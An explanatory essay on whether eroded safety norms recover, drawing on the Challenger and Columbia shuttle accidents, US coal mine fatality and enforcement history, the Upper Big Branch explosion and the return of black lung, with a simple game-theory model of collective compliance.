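# Whether an industry's safety norms can recover once they have eroded

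## What a safety norm is, how it erodes, and what counts as recovery

A safety norm is a safety practice that firms or professionals follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object if they do not. An auditor follows one by refusing to sign doubtful accounts, and an engineer by refusing to approve a launch until someone has shown that it is safe. Some of these practices are backed by law, some by a professional code, and some only by habit. Firms in coal mining, drug manufacturing, banking, auditing, nuclear power and chemicals have at various times let such practices slip and then come under pressure to restore them. The companies that build the most capable AI models are now in a similar position.

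Erosion means a lasting decline in how well people follow a safety norm, or in how much the norm demands of them, whether or not the written rule changes. For example, if a rule requires a second engineer to check every calculation and that engineer starts signing without looking, the norm has eroded even though the written rule is the same. Recovery means a return to at least the earlier level of practice, and it must be visible in conduct or outcomes. Relapse means renewed erosion after a recovery.

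A new law or pledge does not meet that test for recovery. A legislature can pass a statute but leave the inspectorate unstaffed. A company can pledge to do what it already does, or open a safety office that has no power to stop anything. A recovery may well start with laws and pledges, but they show only what people intend. Better evidence comes from inspection results, injury and failure rates, and occasions when somebody stopped work and accepted the loss. Even outcomes can mislead where accidents are rare, because an organisation can avoid them for years by luck. The US Space Shuttle programme, which investigators have twice documented in great detail, illustrates most of these difficulties.

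### Normalization of deviance: the Shuttle before 1986

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch and developed from them the idea of normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

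The departure in this case concerned the seals in the Shuttle's two booster rockets. Each rocket consisted of steel segments stacked end to end, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, kept the burning gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. By the original design standard this was a failure, but NASA did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight and continued to fly the Shuttle.

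A year later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, won a long argument about the second ring. Tests had shown that the joint bent open as pressure rose, so the backup ring might not seal. Marshall reclassified the joint as a part whose single failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA required such systems to survive one failure, and in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight, headquarters signed a waiver, though the requirement itself remained in force. Much of the paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall continued to list the joint as having a working backup, and one tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

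The ring damage recurred on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA approved the next launch on that margin of about 5 per cent, accepting in writing that some erosion might occur. Damage that nobody had expected to see now had an official limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, agreed when a commission member suggested to him that the criteria for flight had risen along with the damage.

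In April 1985, erosion in the joint at the booster's nozzle exceeded the forecasts. Reviewers had predicted at most 0.070 inches on the first ring and 0.004 on the second, but engineers found 0.171 and 0.032 and concluded that the first ring had probably never sealed. Marshall placed a formal launch constraint on the following flights, but they still took place. The Rogers Commission later counted the flights with problems in the joints between segments, the kind that failed on *Challenger*. It found problems on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. NASA already had all the figures, but no one had compared them.

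Five days before the Challenger launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the O-ring problem as closed. Two managers testified that this was a clerical error. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flight experience. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

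There are two ways to read this history, and they call for different remedies. The Rogers Commission stressed that the people who made the final decision did not know the joint's recent history, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and would very probably not have launched had they known. Vaughan at first took the commission's evidence to describe managers who broke the rules to meet a schedule, but in the archives she found people who had followed NASA's procedures closely. They had examined each instance of damage, applied a fix, flown again, and treated the safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. If she is right, dismissing the managers would have changed little, because their successors would have inherited the same files and definition of acceptable damage.

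Her account fits the people who made the decisions, to whom the damage had become normal, but several of those closest to the joint were growing more alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that the company stood to lose a flight if it did not put a team on the problem at once. A colleague, Robert Ebeling, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal. NASA had once required its engineers to show that a launch was safe. That norm had given way by the evening before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had to show that it was unsafe and could not, because nobody had paid for the tests.

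### Reform after *Challenger*, and *Columbia*

The Rogers Commission asked for a new booster joint, a flight rate that NASA's resources could support, and a safety office at headquarters that had direct authority across the agency and was independent of the programmes it watched. NASA did much of this. It spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the booster before flying again in September 1988. It also moved management of the Shuttle from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters so that warnings would reach senior leaders more easily.

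NASA also opened the safety office in July 1986. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that the head of the office never received direct authority, and that safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but NASA left the funding as it was.

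The reforms that had taken hold began to weaken soon afterwards, as Part Two of the board's report, *Why The Accident Occurred*, traces year by year. In early 1991 NASA planned to cut the Shuttle's budget by 3 to 5 per cent annually, in response to a feeling that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission. Over the following decade the budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. The workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that NASA oversee it considerably less. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after an earlier fatal fire, replied that this smacked of complacency, but NASA followed the committee's advice.

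In February 1996 NASA also moved management of the programme back to Houston, where it had been before the *Challenger* accident. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters, called the move a safety issue, lost the argument and resigned. That autumn NASA handed much of the Shuttle's daily operation to a private contractor, United Space Alliance, and gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points along with it.

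Not all outside reviewers saw danger in this. A 1994 review found that the first cuts had come mainly from efficiencies, and in November 1996 the safety panel itself reported that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The Shuttle's 87 missions without a major accident between the return to flight and the loss of *Columbia* seemed to support these findings. But a run of 87 safe flights would happen about 42 per cent of the time if each flight carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and about 17 per cent of the time at 1 in 50. Such a record therefore cannot show whether a programme has recovered its standards or lost them again. The programme's conduct was better evidence. In 1999 a review team that NASA had set up after several close calls reported that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

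*Columbia* was lost because of insulating foam, which had been coming off the Shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the vehicle for years. Like the burned O-rings, the foam strikes were something the design did not allow for. But they had only ever damaged tiles that NASA expected to replace anyway, and engineers came to class them as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower status than they had given earlier losses of foam from the same place, and they let the deadline for a fix slip until after *Columbia*'s next flight.

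On that flight, in January 2003, foam hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but the engineers couldn't do that without the pictures themselves. The shuttle broke up on its return, and its crew of seven died.

The board concluded that by the eve of the accident several practices from 1986 "had returned to NASA", including schedule pressure, too little concern over deviations, and a safety organisation that kept silent. Elsewhere it wrote that the causes of the *Challenger* failure "have not been fixed". Under the definitions above, NASA recovered and then relapsed if the practices had returned, but never recovered if they had not been fixed.

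The record supports each claim for a different part of the system. Management from headquarters was a real change that lasted about ten years, until an explicit decision ended it in 1996. The independent safety office never existed in the form the commission had asked for, so that reform failed from the start, although it would have looked complete on a 1987 organisation chart.

According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the board compares the two accidents. The chapter's finding of normalization of deviance in 2003 is therefore an application of her theory, not an independent test of it. The budget figures, the 1990 audit and the 1999 review do not depend on her theory, and they establish that oversight weakened.

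The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the cycle to continue, writing that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". There is some evidence of this outside NASA. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies filed fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more on clinical trials, but the effect wore off, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. The study used patents and papers as indirect measures of where companies put their effort, so it doesn't establish how safe the drugs were.

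### Drift under cost and workload

Vaughan's theory explains why people stop seeing a departure as a departure, but it explains less about why the departures keep going in the same direction. The standard account of that is by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictures an organisation as moving within a space with three edges. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the work is more than people can do beyond the second, and the operation is no longer safe beyond the third.

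Inside this space people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variations would cancel out if nothing favoured some over others, but managers reward the ones that save money and workers keep the ones that save effort. These pressures push work away from the first two edges and slowly toward the third, even if nobody decides to be less safe. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made sensible savings at different times, and none of them could see the combined effect.

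Backup systems make the movement harder to notice. A dangerous plant usually has several layers of protection, so when one layer lapses nothing visible happens, and the person who let it lapse concludes that it was not needed. Whether the lapse is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, which that person cannot easily see. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay under steady cost pressure. He therefore thought that the particular mistake that sets off an accident explains little, since some other ordinary variation would have set it off later.

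In Rasmussen's scheme, a safety campaign counteracts the pressures of cost and workload only for as long as it is kept up, because those pressures do not go away. Wider safety margins may not last either, since people adapt and use them up. He thought it more promising to show people where the limit of safe operation lies and to let them practise working near it.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation, reproduced the drift under a variety of scenarios. This shows that the account is coherent, but the simulation did not measure anything in a real firm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies these ideas to AI companies, cites a review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of such dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That support is fairly broad, but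 the best-documented cases are those that investigators examined after a disaster. An organisation that drifted and then corrected itself leaves no commission report, so nobody knows how often drift ends in an accident and how often somebody stops it.

### Why a lost norm is hard to restore

NASA had no competitor flying Shuttles, but in an industry, how much a firm benefits from being careful depends on what its rivals do. When most firms keep a practice, customers, insurers and staff come to expect it and avoid a firm that lacks it, but nobody asks about it when few firms keep it. Rivals also matter under shared fate, where one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry, because being careful does little for a firm if a careless rival can ruin it anyway.

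A small model with invented figures illustrates the consequences. An industry has eleven firms, so each has ten rivals. Complying with a safety norm costs a firm 6 and brings it 10 times the share of its rivals that also comply. A firm that ignores the norm pays nothing and gains nothing. If a firm expects a share *p* of its rivals to comply, complying is worth 10*p* − 6 to it, so it complies only if it expects more than 60 per cent of them to do so.

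| Share of rivals expected to comply | Advantage of complying, no fine | Advantage of complying, certain fine of 7 for not complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6 | +1 |
| 30% | −3 | +4 |
| 60% | 0 | +7 |
| 80% | +2 | +9 |
| 100% | +4 | +11 |

Without a fine, the industry has two stable outcomes. If every firm complies, each earns 4, and a firm that stops complying would earn 0, so none wants to stop. If no firm complies, each earns 0, and a firm that complies alone would earn −6, so none wants to start. The firms, costs and benefits are the same in both outcomes, and only the firms' expectations differ.

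Now suppose that fierce competition raises the cost of complying from 6 to 11 for a year. A firm then loses 1 by complying even if every rival complies too, and the norm collapses. The next year the cost returns to 6, but the norm does not recover, because each firm now expects the others not to comply. As long as firms expect that, a lower cost would bring them back only if it fell below zero, meaning that somebody paid them to comply. Without the bad year, the norm would have survived indefinitely at a cost of 6, so a norm can be harder to restore than to keep.

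One well-meaning firm cannot restore the norm by itself. If it alone complies again, it loses 6. Each of the other firms then has one complying rival in ten, so joining would bring in 1 and cost 6. They don't join, and the first firm keeps losing money until it gives up.

A joint move can work. If eight of the eleven firms return on the same day, each sees seven of its ten rivals complying and gains 1. The remaining three see eight of ten complying and stand to gain 2, so they follow. Timing is the difficulty, because each of the eight must believe that the others will return that day. A pledge helps only if it raises that belief above the 60 per cent mark.

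A fine can work whatever a firm believes about its rivals. If a firm that ignores the norm is certain to pay 7, complying is cheaper no matter what the others do, as the last column of the table shows. But the fine has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the expected fine is only 1.4, and in an industry where no one complies, a firm still saves money by ignoring the norm. A law that nobody enforces does not change firms' incentives in the model, which is why an outside enforcer is important. This is a body independent of the firms that can inspect them and penalize them or stop their work.

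The result assumes that a firm which ignores the norm gets none of the benefit, which is not always true in practice. If the public trusts the whole industry because most firms are careful, a careless firm benefits from that trust too. It then earns 10*p* without paying the 6. Every firm does better by ignoring the norm, whatever the others do, so a joint promise to follow it breaks down. Only a penalty worth more than 6 will hold such an industry to the norm. Real industries probably lie somewhere between the two versions, and where they lie matters a great deal for self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes, checks and enforces its own rules.

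The model also leaves out drift. It implies that a regulator could fine everyone back into compliance and then abolish the fine, and the norm would hold by itself. Rasmussen's argument and the Shuttle's history in the 1990s both suggest this is too hopeful, because the people who have to comply remain under pressure to save money and effort.

### Four questions for each case

Any claim that an industry has recovered a safety norm can be broken down into four questions.

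1. What eroded? The answer has to name a practice, such as proving a launch safe before flying. "Safety culture" is too vague for anyone to check whether it came back.
2. What triggered a response? It may have been a disaster, a scandal, a lawsuit or a warning from inside, and what matters is whether it changed the costs and expectations that had kept firms from complying.
3. Who enforced it? The enforcer may be a government inspector, an industry body, a court or nobody, and it may or may not have had the power to stop work.
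4. How long did it last? This calls for evidence of conduct or outcomes well after the publicity has faded, and where accidents are rare, for more than a run of good years.

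## Fatal accidents in US coal mines

Coal mining allows a longer test of recovery than the Space Shuttle does, because there are death counts for every year since 1900. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects US mines, lists 3,242 deaths in 1907 and 8 in 2025 in its *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. The industry also shrank enormously in that time, so deaths per miner are a better guide to whether the work became safer.

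### Laws that followed disasters

In December 1907 an explosion at the Monongah mines in West Virginia killed 362 men. Four more explosions elsewhere that month brought the toll to 703, as Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker recount in *Underground Coal Mine Disasters 1900*. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines to do research and investigate accidents, but federal inspectors had no right to enter a mine until 1941. In 1947, after 111 men died at Centralia in Illinois, Congress authorised the first federal safety regulations for coal, but it gave nobody the power to enforce them, and the law expired after a year.

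Inspectors gained enforcement powers slowly. A 1952 law allowed some enforcement but exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 workers. In 1966 Congress extended the law to small underground mines and let inspectors order miners out of an area when the operator had no excuse for breaking the rules. In November 1968, when many safety specialists thought major disasters were over, an explosion at the Farmington No. 9 mine in West Virginia killed 78 men. The Coal Act of 1969, passed 62 years after Monongah, covered every coal mine and required four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines. It also introduced fines for violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones.

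In 1976 two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 people, several of them inspectors. The Mine Act of 1977 moved enforcement to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), within the Department of Labor, and strengthened miners' rights. It also set up the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal where operators can contest inspectors' findings.

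The next major law followed an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006. Twelve men died, eleven of them from carbon monoxide while they waited for rescue. The MINER Act of that year required emergency plans, extra breathing devices, and better communication and shelter for trapped miners. These measures do more to help miners survive accidents than to prevent them. That may be why *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found no measurable change in severe accidents after the law.

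| Year | Event | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Monongah | 680,492 | 3,242 | 4.76 |
| 1910 | Bureau of Mines | 725,030 | 2,821 | 3.89 |
| 1952 | Limited enforcement | 401,329 | 548 | 1.37 |
| 1968 | Farmington | 134,467 | 311 | 2.31 |
| 1977 | Mine Act | 237,506 | 139 | 0.59 |
| 2006 | Sago, MINER Act | 122,975 | 47 | 0.38 |
| 2010 | Upper Big Branch | 135,500 | 48 | 0.35 |
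| 2025 | Latest full year | 62,246 | 8 | 0.13 |

Congress passed mine safety laws in response to disasters, but disasters caused only a minority of the deaths. About 21,400 coal miners died from 1900 to 1909, and 3,660 of them, or 17 per cent, died in accidents that killed five or more people. Most of the others died in accidents that killed one to three miners, often roof falls, and these accidents did not lead to new laws.

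### Mechanisation, surface mining and a smaller workforce

Machines, surface mining and falling employment could have reduced deaths without these laws. Falling employment clearly explains much of the drop in the total, but it can't by itself explain a drop in deaths per miner. Between 1952 and 1968, rapid mechanisation put fewer miners at risk but didn't make those who remained safer. The workforce shrank by two-thirds and annual deaths fell from 548 to 311, but deaths per miner rose. Even without the 78 men killed at Farmington, the 1968 rate would have been 1.73 per 1,000, still above the 1952 rate.

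After the 1969 law, the workforce nearly doubled, from 133,302 in 1969 to 260,429 in 1979, while annual deaths fell from 203 to 144. The five-year average death rate, which is less affected by single disasters, fell from 1.75 per 1,000 workers in 1965–69 to 0.57 in 1975–79. MSHA's figures include office workers from 1973 onward, which makes the later rates slightly too low, but the rate had already fallen to 0.96 in 1972.

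The growth of surface mining is harder to rule out as an explanation, because surface mines are safer than underground ones and the table doesn't separate the two. If underground mines had become no safer, the underground share of the workforce would have had to fall by two-thirds in a decade to produce the drop in the death rate, even if nobody ever died at a surface mine. Most coal miners still worked underground at the end of the 1970s, so the shift to the surface probably explains some of the improvement, but not most of it.

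Federal enforcement does not explain the whole decline in deaths, because the death rate fell by about two-thirds between 1910 and 1952, when federal inspectors had little or no power to punish anyone. The decline had stalled by about 1950 and resumed only around the time that fines and quarterly inspections began. This fits the view that the 1969 law made a large difference, though the timing alone cannot separate the law's effect from that of the public anger and union pressure that produced it.

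### Upper Big Branch

The precautions against a mine explosion are simple and well known. Ventilation carries methane away, water sprays cool the cutting machine, and crushed stone, which miners call rock dust, stops coal dust from burning. All three had lapsed at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. On 5 April 2010 a cutting machine with worn bits and seven missing spray nozzles probably ignited a pocket of methane. The burning gas set off coal dust that had built up throughout the mine, and the explosion killed 29 people, some of them almost a mile away.

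MSHA investigators found that the company had kept two sets of books. Managers recorded some hazards in an internal production log but left them out of the legally required examination book, which inspectors read. Staff on the surface warned crews underground when inspectors arrived, giving the crews time to fix or hide problems. When a foreman stopped production to repair the ventilation, the subsidiary's president threatened to "get rid of every one of you". MSHA ran an anonymous hotline but received no complaint about conditions underground for about four years before the explosion. The mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported.

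Managers who hide a hazard from an inspector know that they are breaking a rule, so Diane Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance does not describe them very well. The NASA engineers she studied recorded the damage to the O-rings and argued openly that it was acceptable. Some miners may have come to see the dust as normal, but the people running the mine mainly needed a reason to act on what they already knew.

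In a review of its own conduct, MSHA (2012) counted 684 violations that its inspectors had cited at the mine in the 18 months before the explosion. In fiscal year 2009, the mine received more citations and orders for inexcusable failures than any other in the country. The proposed penalties came to $1.3 million, or about $1,900 per violation. Under the earlier model, the fines were likely but too small to make compliance cheaper than violating the rules.

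MSHA had stronger enforcement tools but did not use them properly. The district office failed to send eight violations to headquarters for possible treatment as "flagrant", a category with much higher fines. It also skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the law, because it lacked staff. Under the Mine Act, when a mine has a pattern of violations, each further serious violation leads to an order withdrawing miners from the affected area. A computer error at headquarters left Upper Big Branch off the list of mines that MSHA was considering for this sanction.

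Operators could also use the appeals system to delay that sanction. At the time, a contested citation did not count toward a pattern until the case was over. Penalties rose steeply after Sago, operators contested far more of them, and thousands of cases piled up at the Review Commission. Massey contested many of the citations at Upper Big Branch.

The inspectorate had also declined. Budget cuts before 2006 had driven out experienced inspectors, and although MSHA then hired replacements, a new inspector needs about two years of training. All but one of the inspectors who led regular inspections at Upper Big Branch had joined after the 2006 disasters, and the most experienced had been with the agency for 52 months. Some were still following an outdated procedure for sampling rock dust. In 2004 MSHA's technical staff had recommended ways to deal with sudden releases of methane at the mine, but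 the people reviewing its ventilation plan in 2009 did not know about these recommendations. MSHA found no evidence that these failings caused the explosion, though it was reviewing its own conduct. It also conceded that earlier reviews had been better at identifying such problems than at fixing them.

### What followed the explosion

MSHA began impact inspections in April 2010. Inspectors arrive without warning at mines with poor records, sometimes outside normal hours, and may take control of the phones so that nobody can alert the crews underground. Under a 2013 rule, MSHA can count violations toward a pattern as soon as inspectors cite them, even if the operator contests them, and it no longer has to warn the operator first of a possible pattern. The agency also raised the amount of rock dust that mines must use and split the overstretched district in two.

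Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled with federal prosecutors in December 2011. It committed $209 million, including $46.5 million for the victims' families, according to Monforton, a member of the state governor's investigation panel. MSHA imposed a fine of about $10 million, according to EHS Today's *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion*. The U.S. Department of Labor stressed that the agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution.

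A jury had already convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to MSHA about the advance warnings. In 2014 a grand jury indicted Donald Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive. The next year a trial jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the felony charges. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Sending a chief executive to prison over safety violations was very unusual, and other executives must have noticed. But the sentence came six years after the explosion, and a manager deciding today whether to stop production may not expect a similar prosecution.

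### How long caution lasts after a death

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, analysed 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. A fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. The effect then faded and was gone about five years after the accident. Fatal accidents elsewhere in the country lowered a mine's risk by only 2.5 to 3 per cent, and a minor accident at the mine itself lowered it by 7 per cent for a year.

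The following calculation illustrates the fading. BYU, Madsen's university, quotes him as saying that a given mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years. At that rate, 1,000 mines would normally have four fatal accidents a year. Suppose that all 1,000 have just had a fatal accident, that the 85 per cent reduction holds for two years, and that it then shrinks steadily to nothing over the next three. The steady decline is an assumption, and Madsen did not estimate these yearly figures.

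| Year after the accident | Average reduction in risk | Expected fatal accidents per 1,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14% | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0% | 4.0 |

These mines have about 8 fatal accidents in the first five years instead of 20. The second five years are no better than usual, so the ten-year total is about 28 instead of 40. If the early caution had lasted, the ten-year total would have been 6.

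Madsen's data could not show why the effect fades, but he suggested staff turnover, which runs at 37 per cent a year in mining. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only 40 per cent of the people who were there for the accident remain after two years, and 10 per cent after five. This roughly matches when the effect disappears, but it fits the first two years less well, because the effect held up while most of those people were leaving. Something else, perhaps closer attention from managers or inspectors, must have kept people at the mine careful for a while.

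Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied a similar question in underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and got a different result. After a death, MSHA inspected the mine about 31 per cent more often in the following year, and less severe accidents fell by 14 per cent in the second year. But they found no significant change in later deaths or other severe accidents. Deaths are so rare at any one mine that the study could easily have missed a real effect, so the finding weakens Madsen's result without overturning it. The 85 per cent figure is best treated as one study's estimate.

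The study found much larger effects from disasters, defined as accidents that killed at least five people. There were five in the period, including Sago and Upper Big Branch. For each one, the study compared other mines in the same state with their own usual record, while allowing for changes that affected all mines at the time. In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents at these mines were 18 per cent below average and deaths were 80 per cent below. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, because deaths had already been unusually low in some quarters before the disasters. The study found no lasting effect on accidents beyond the second year.

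Extra inspections do not seem to explain the improvement, since MSHA did not increase its activity at these neighbouring mines. The states concerned had about 280 more coal mining managers on average by the second year, which suggests that companies had put more people on supervision. This caution reduced output per hour by 11 per cent. By the study's estimates, the lost output cost $4.84 per hour worked, while the reduction in deaths and injuries was worth $1.93.

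Those sums depend on a value of $6.5 million per life saved and on a doubtful estimate of how many lives were saved. They still help to explain why the caution wears off. The company bears the lost output directly, while much of the benefit goes to miners who never know they were spared an injury. The sums put a dollar figure on the cost pressure that Rasmussen described.

The results might suggest that extra inspections do little, since mines improved without them after a disaster and did not clearly improve with them after a single death. Earlier research that Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite also found that MSHA's enforcement had only very small effects on injuries. All these studies look at somewhat more or less inspection in an industry where every underground mine already gets at least four inspections a year, so they do not show what would happen if inspections stopped. The best evidence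 on that comes from the 1970s, when regular inspections with fines were new and the death rate fell by two-thirds.

### Unionised mines

People inside the mine can also enforce a norm if the company cannot easily punish them for it. The United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, has safety committees at the mines where it represents workers. These committees carry out their own inspections and accompany MSHA's inspectors. Under the union's contract with a large group of operators, a committee can close a hazardous section in extreme cases. Upper Big Branch had no union and therefore no such committee.

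Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for differences such as size, age and mining method, she found that union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, but reported more injuries overall. The likely reason is that union miners are more willing to report minor injuries such as a strained back or a sore knee, while deaths and amputations are hard to hide at any mine. Total reported injuries can therefore mislead as a measure of whether a safety norm has recovered, because a mine may report fewer injuries when its workers are afraid to report them.

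Morantz could not prove that the unions caused the difference. Too few mines gained or lost a union during the period for her to usefully compare the same mine before and after. She also had no data on miners' pay or personal characteristics. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions, although their data were poorer and strikes were common at the time. If the effect is real, a shrinking share of underground mines has benefited from it, because the share with a union fell from 18.4 per cent in 1993 to 8.9 per cent in 2010.

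### The record since 2010

The improvement that followed the disasters of 2006 and 2010 has lasted so far. MSHA's death rate per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people, averaged 0.033 in the fiscal years 2000 to 2004 and 0.015 from 2012 to 2025, with no clear trend within the later period. Many things changed at once, including the closure of more than half the country's coal mines, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the new enforcement measures. But more than three times Madsen's five years have passed since Upper Big Branch, which suggests that something more durable than the memory of that disaster is sustaining the improvement.

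Inspection is one possible explanation. MSHA's inspectors spent 163 hours at the average coal mine in 2005, 257 in 2010 and still 224 in 2025. Penalties have fallen more, from about $54,000 per mine in 2011 to $33,000 in 2025.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, September 2026), a report by advocates for miners, describes understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA and staff reductions at the Review Commission since January 2025. The report is mainly concerned with black lung, a dust disease that has returned in the same mines. Fatal accidents show no sign of a relapse yet. A death in October 2026 was the first at a West Virginia coal mine in six months (Douglas 2026, *Kanawha County Coal Mine Fatality Is First In 6 Months*), and Kentucky had its second coal mining death of the year in November (Tate 2026, *Truck driver's death in Harlan County is Kentucky's 2nd coal mining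 fatality*).

But it is too early to tell what effect the cuts will have. MSHA was still affected in 2010 by the loss of inspectors before 2006, so the damage from losing experienced staff can take years to appear. The annual death count is also now so low that a single accident could greatly increase it. Another explosion as deadly as Upper Big Branch would have raised the 2025 total from 8 to 37, and the rate to 0.59 per 1,000 miners, the same as in 1977.

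## Black lung in US coal miners

Accident deaths in US coal mines have stayed low since 2010, but over the same years black lung, which the industry had largely brought under control, came back. Black lung, or coal workers' pneumoconiosis, is lung scarring caused by breathing coal and rock dust for years. In 1999, about 7 per cent of veteran underground miners in central Appalachia (Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia) had it. The latest figure is 32 per cent, the highest since 1978, according to Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026).

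### The disease and the 1969 dust limits

Fine dust lodges deep in the lungs, and scar tissue forms around it. The most harmful part of the dust is silica, a mineral in the rock above and below the coal, which is about 20 times as toxic as coal dust. In *As black lung surges in Appalachia, Trump administration halts enforcement* (Frazier, 2026), the reporter Howard Berkes explains that the lungs cannot expel silica particles, so the scarring keeps building up. In the simple form of the disease, an X-ray shows only small spots. A miner with a scar more than a centimetre across has progressive massive fibrosis, the severe form, which is disabling and often fatal. Neither form has a cure. Some miners receive a lung transplant, but half of recipients die in less than seven years.

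American doctors described miners coughing up black sputum as early as the 1830s. Perkins and colleagues recount that well into the twentieth century, mine operators and health authorities dismissed concerns about dust, and doctors diagnosed "miner's asthma". After the Farmington explosion of 1968, miners, their wives and sympathetic doctors campaigned for a law that would cover dust as well as explosions. Anger over the explosion therefore did much to bring about the first national protection against the slower harm of black lung.

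The Coal Act of 1969 limited dust to 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and to 2 milligrams from the end of 1972. It controlled silica indirectly, by lowering the dust limit when silica made up more than 5 per cent of a mine's dust. The limit in milligrams then became 10 divided by that percentage, so dust with 20 per cent silica could reach only 0.5 milligrams. This formula allowed at most 100 micrograms (0.1 milligrams) of silica per cubic metre. When a silica reading exceeded 100 micrograms, the regulator lowered the mine's dust limit, and the operator risked a fine only if later dust samples exceeded the new limit.

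The Act also created a programme of free chest X-rays, which the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, has run ever since. In the mid-1970s more than 30 per cent of the veteran miners who came for screening had black lung. By the late 1990s only about 5 per cent did (Blackley, Halldin and Laney, 2018, *Continued Increase in Prevalence of Coal Workers’ Pneumoconiosis in the United States*). This recovery in miners' health lasted about a quarter of a century.

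### From 7 per cent to 32 per cent

NIOSH offers each working coal miner an X-ray at the start of their career, another three years later, and then one about every five years. At least two certified readers must agree on the result. The figures below come from this programme and cover working underground miners with at least 25 years in the job.

| Years of screening | Region | Miners with black lung |
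|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | United States | over 30% |
| Late 1990s | United States | about 5% |
| 1999 | Central Appalachia | 7% |
| 2013–17 | Central Appalachia | 20.6% |
| About 2021–25 | Central Appalachia | 32.5% |

The last figure, which NIOSH published in August 2026, is based on only 280 miners, 91 of whom had the disease. If they were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 27 and 38 per cent, so the rise from 20.6 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

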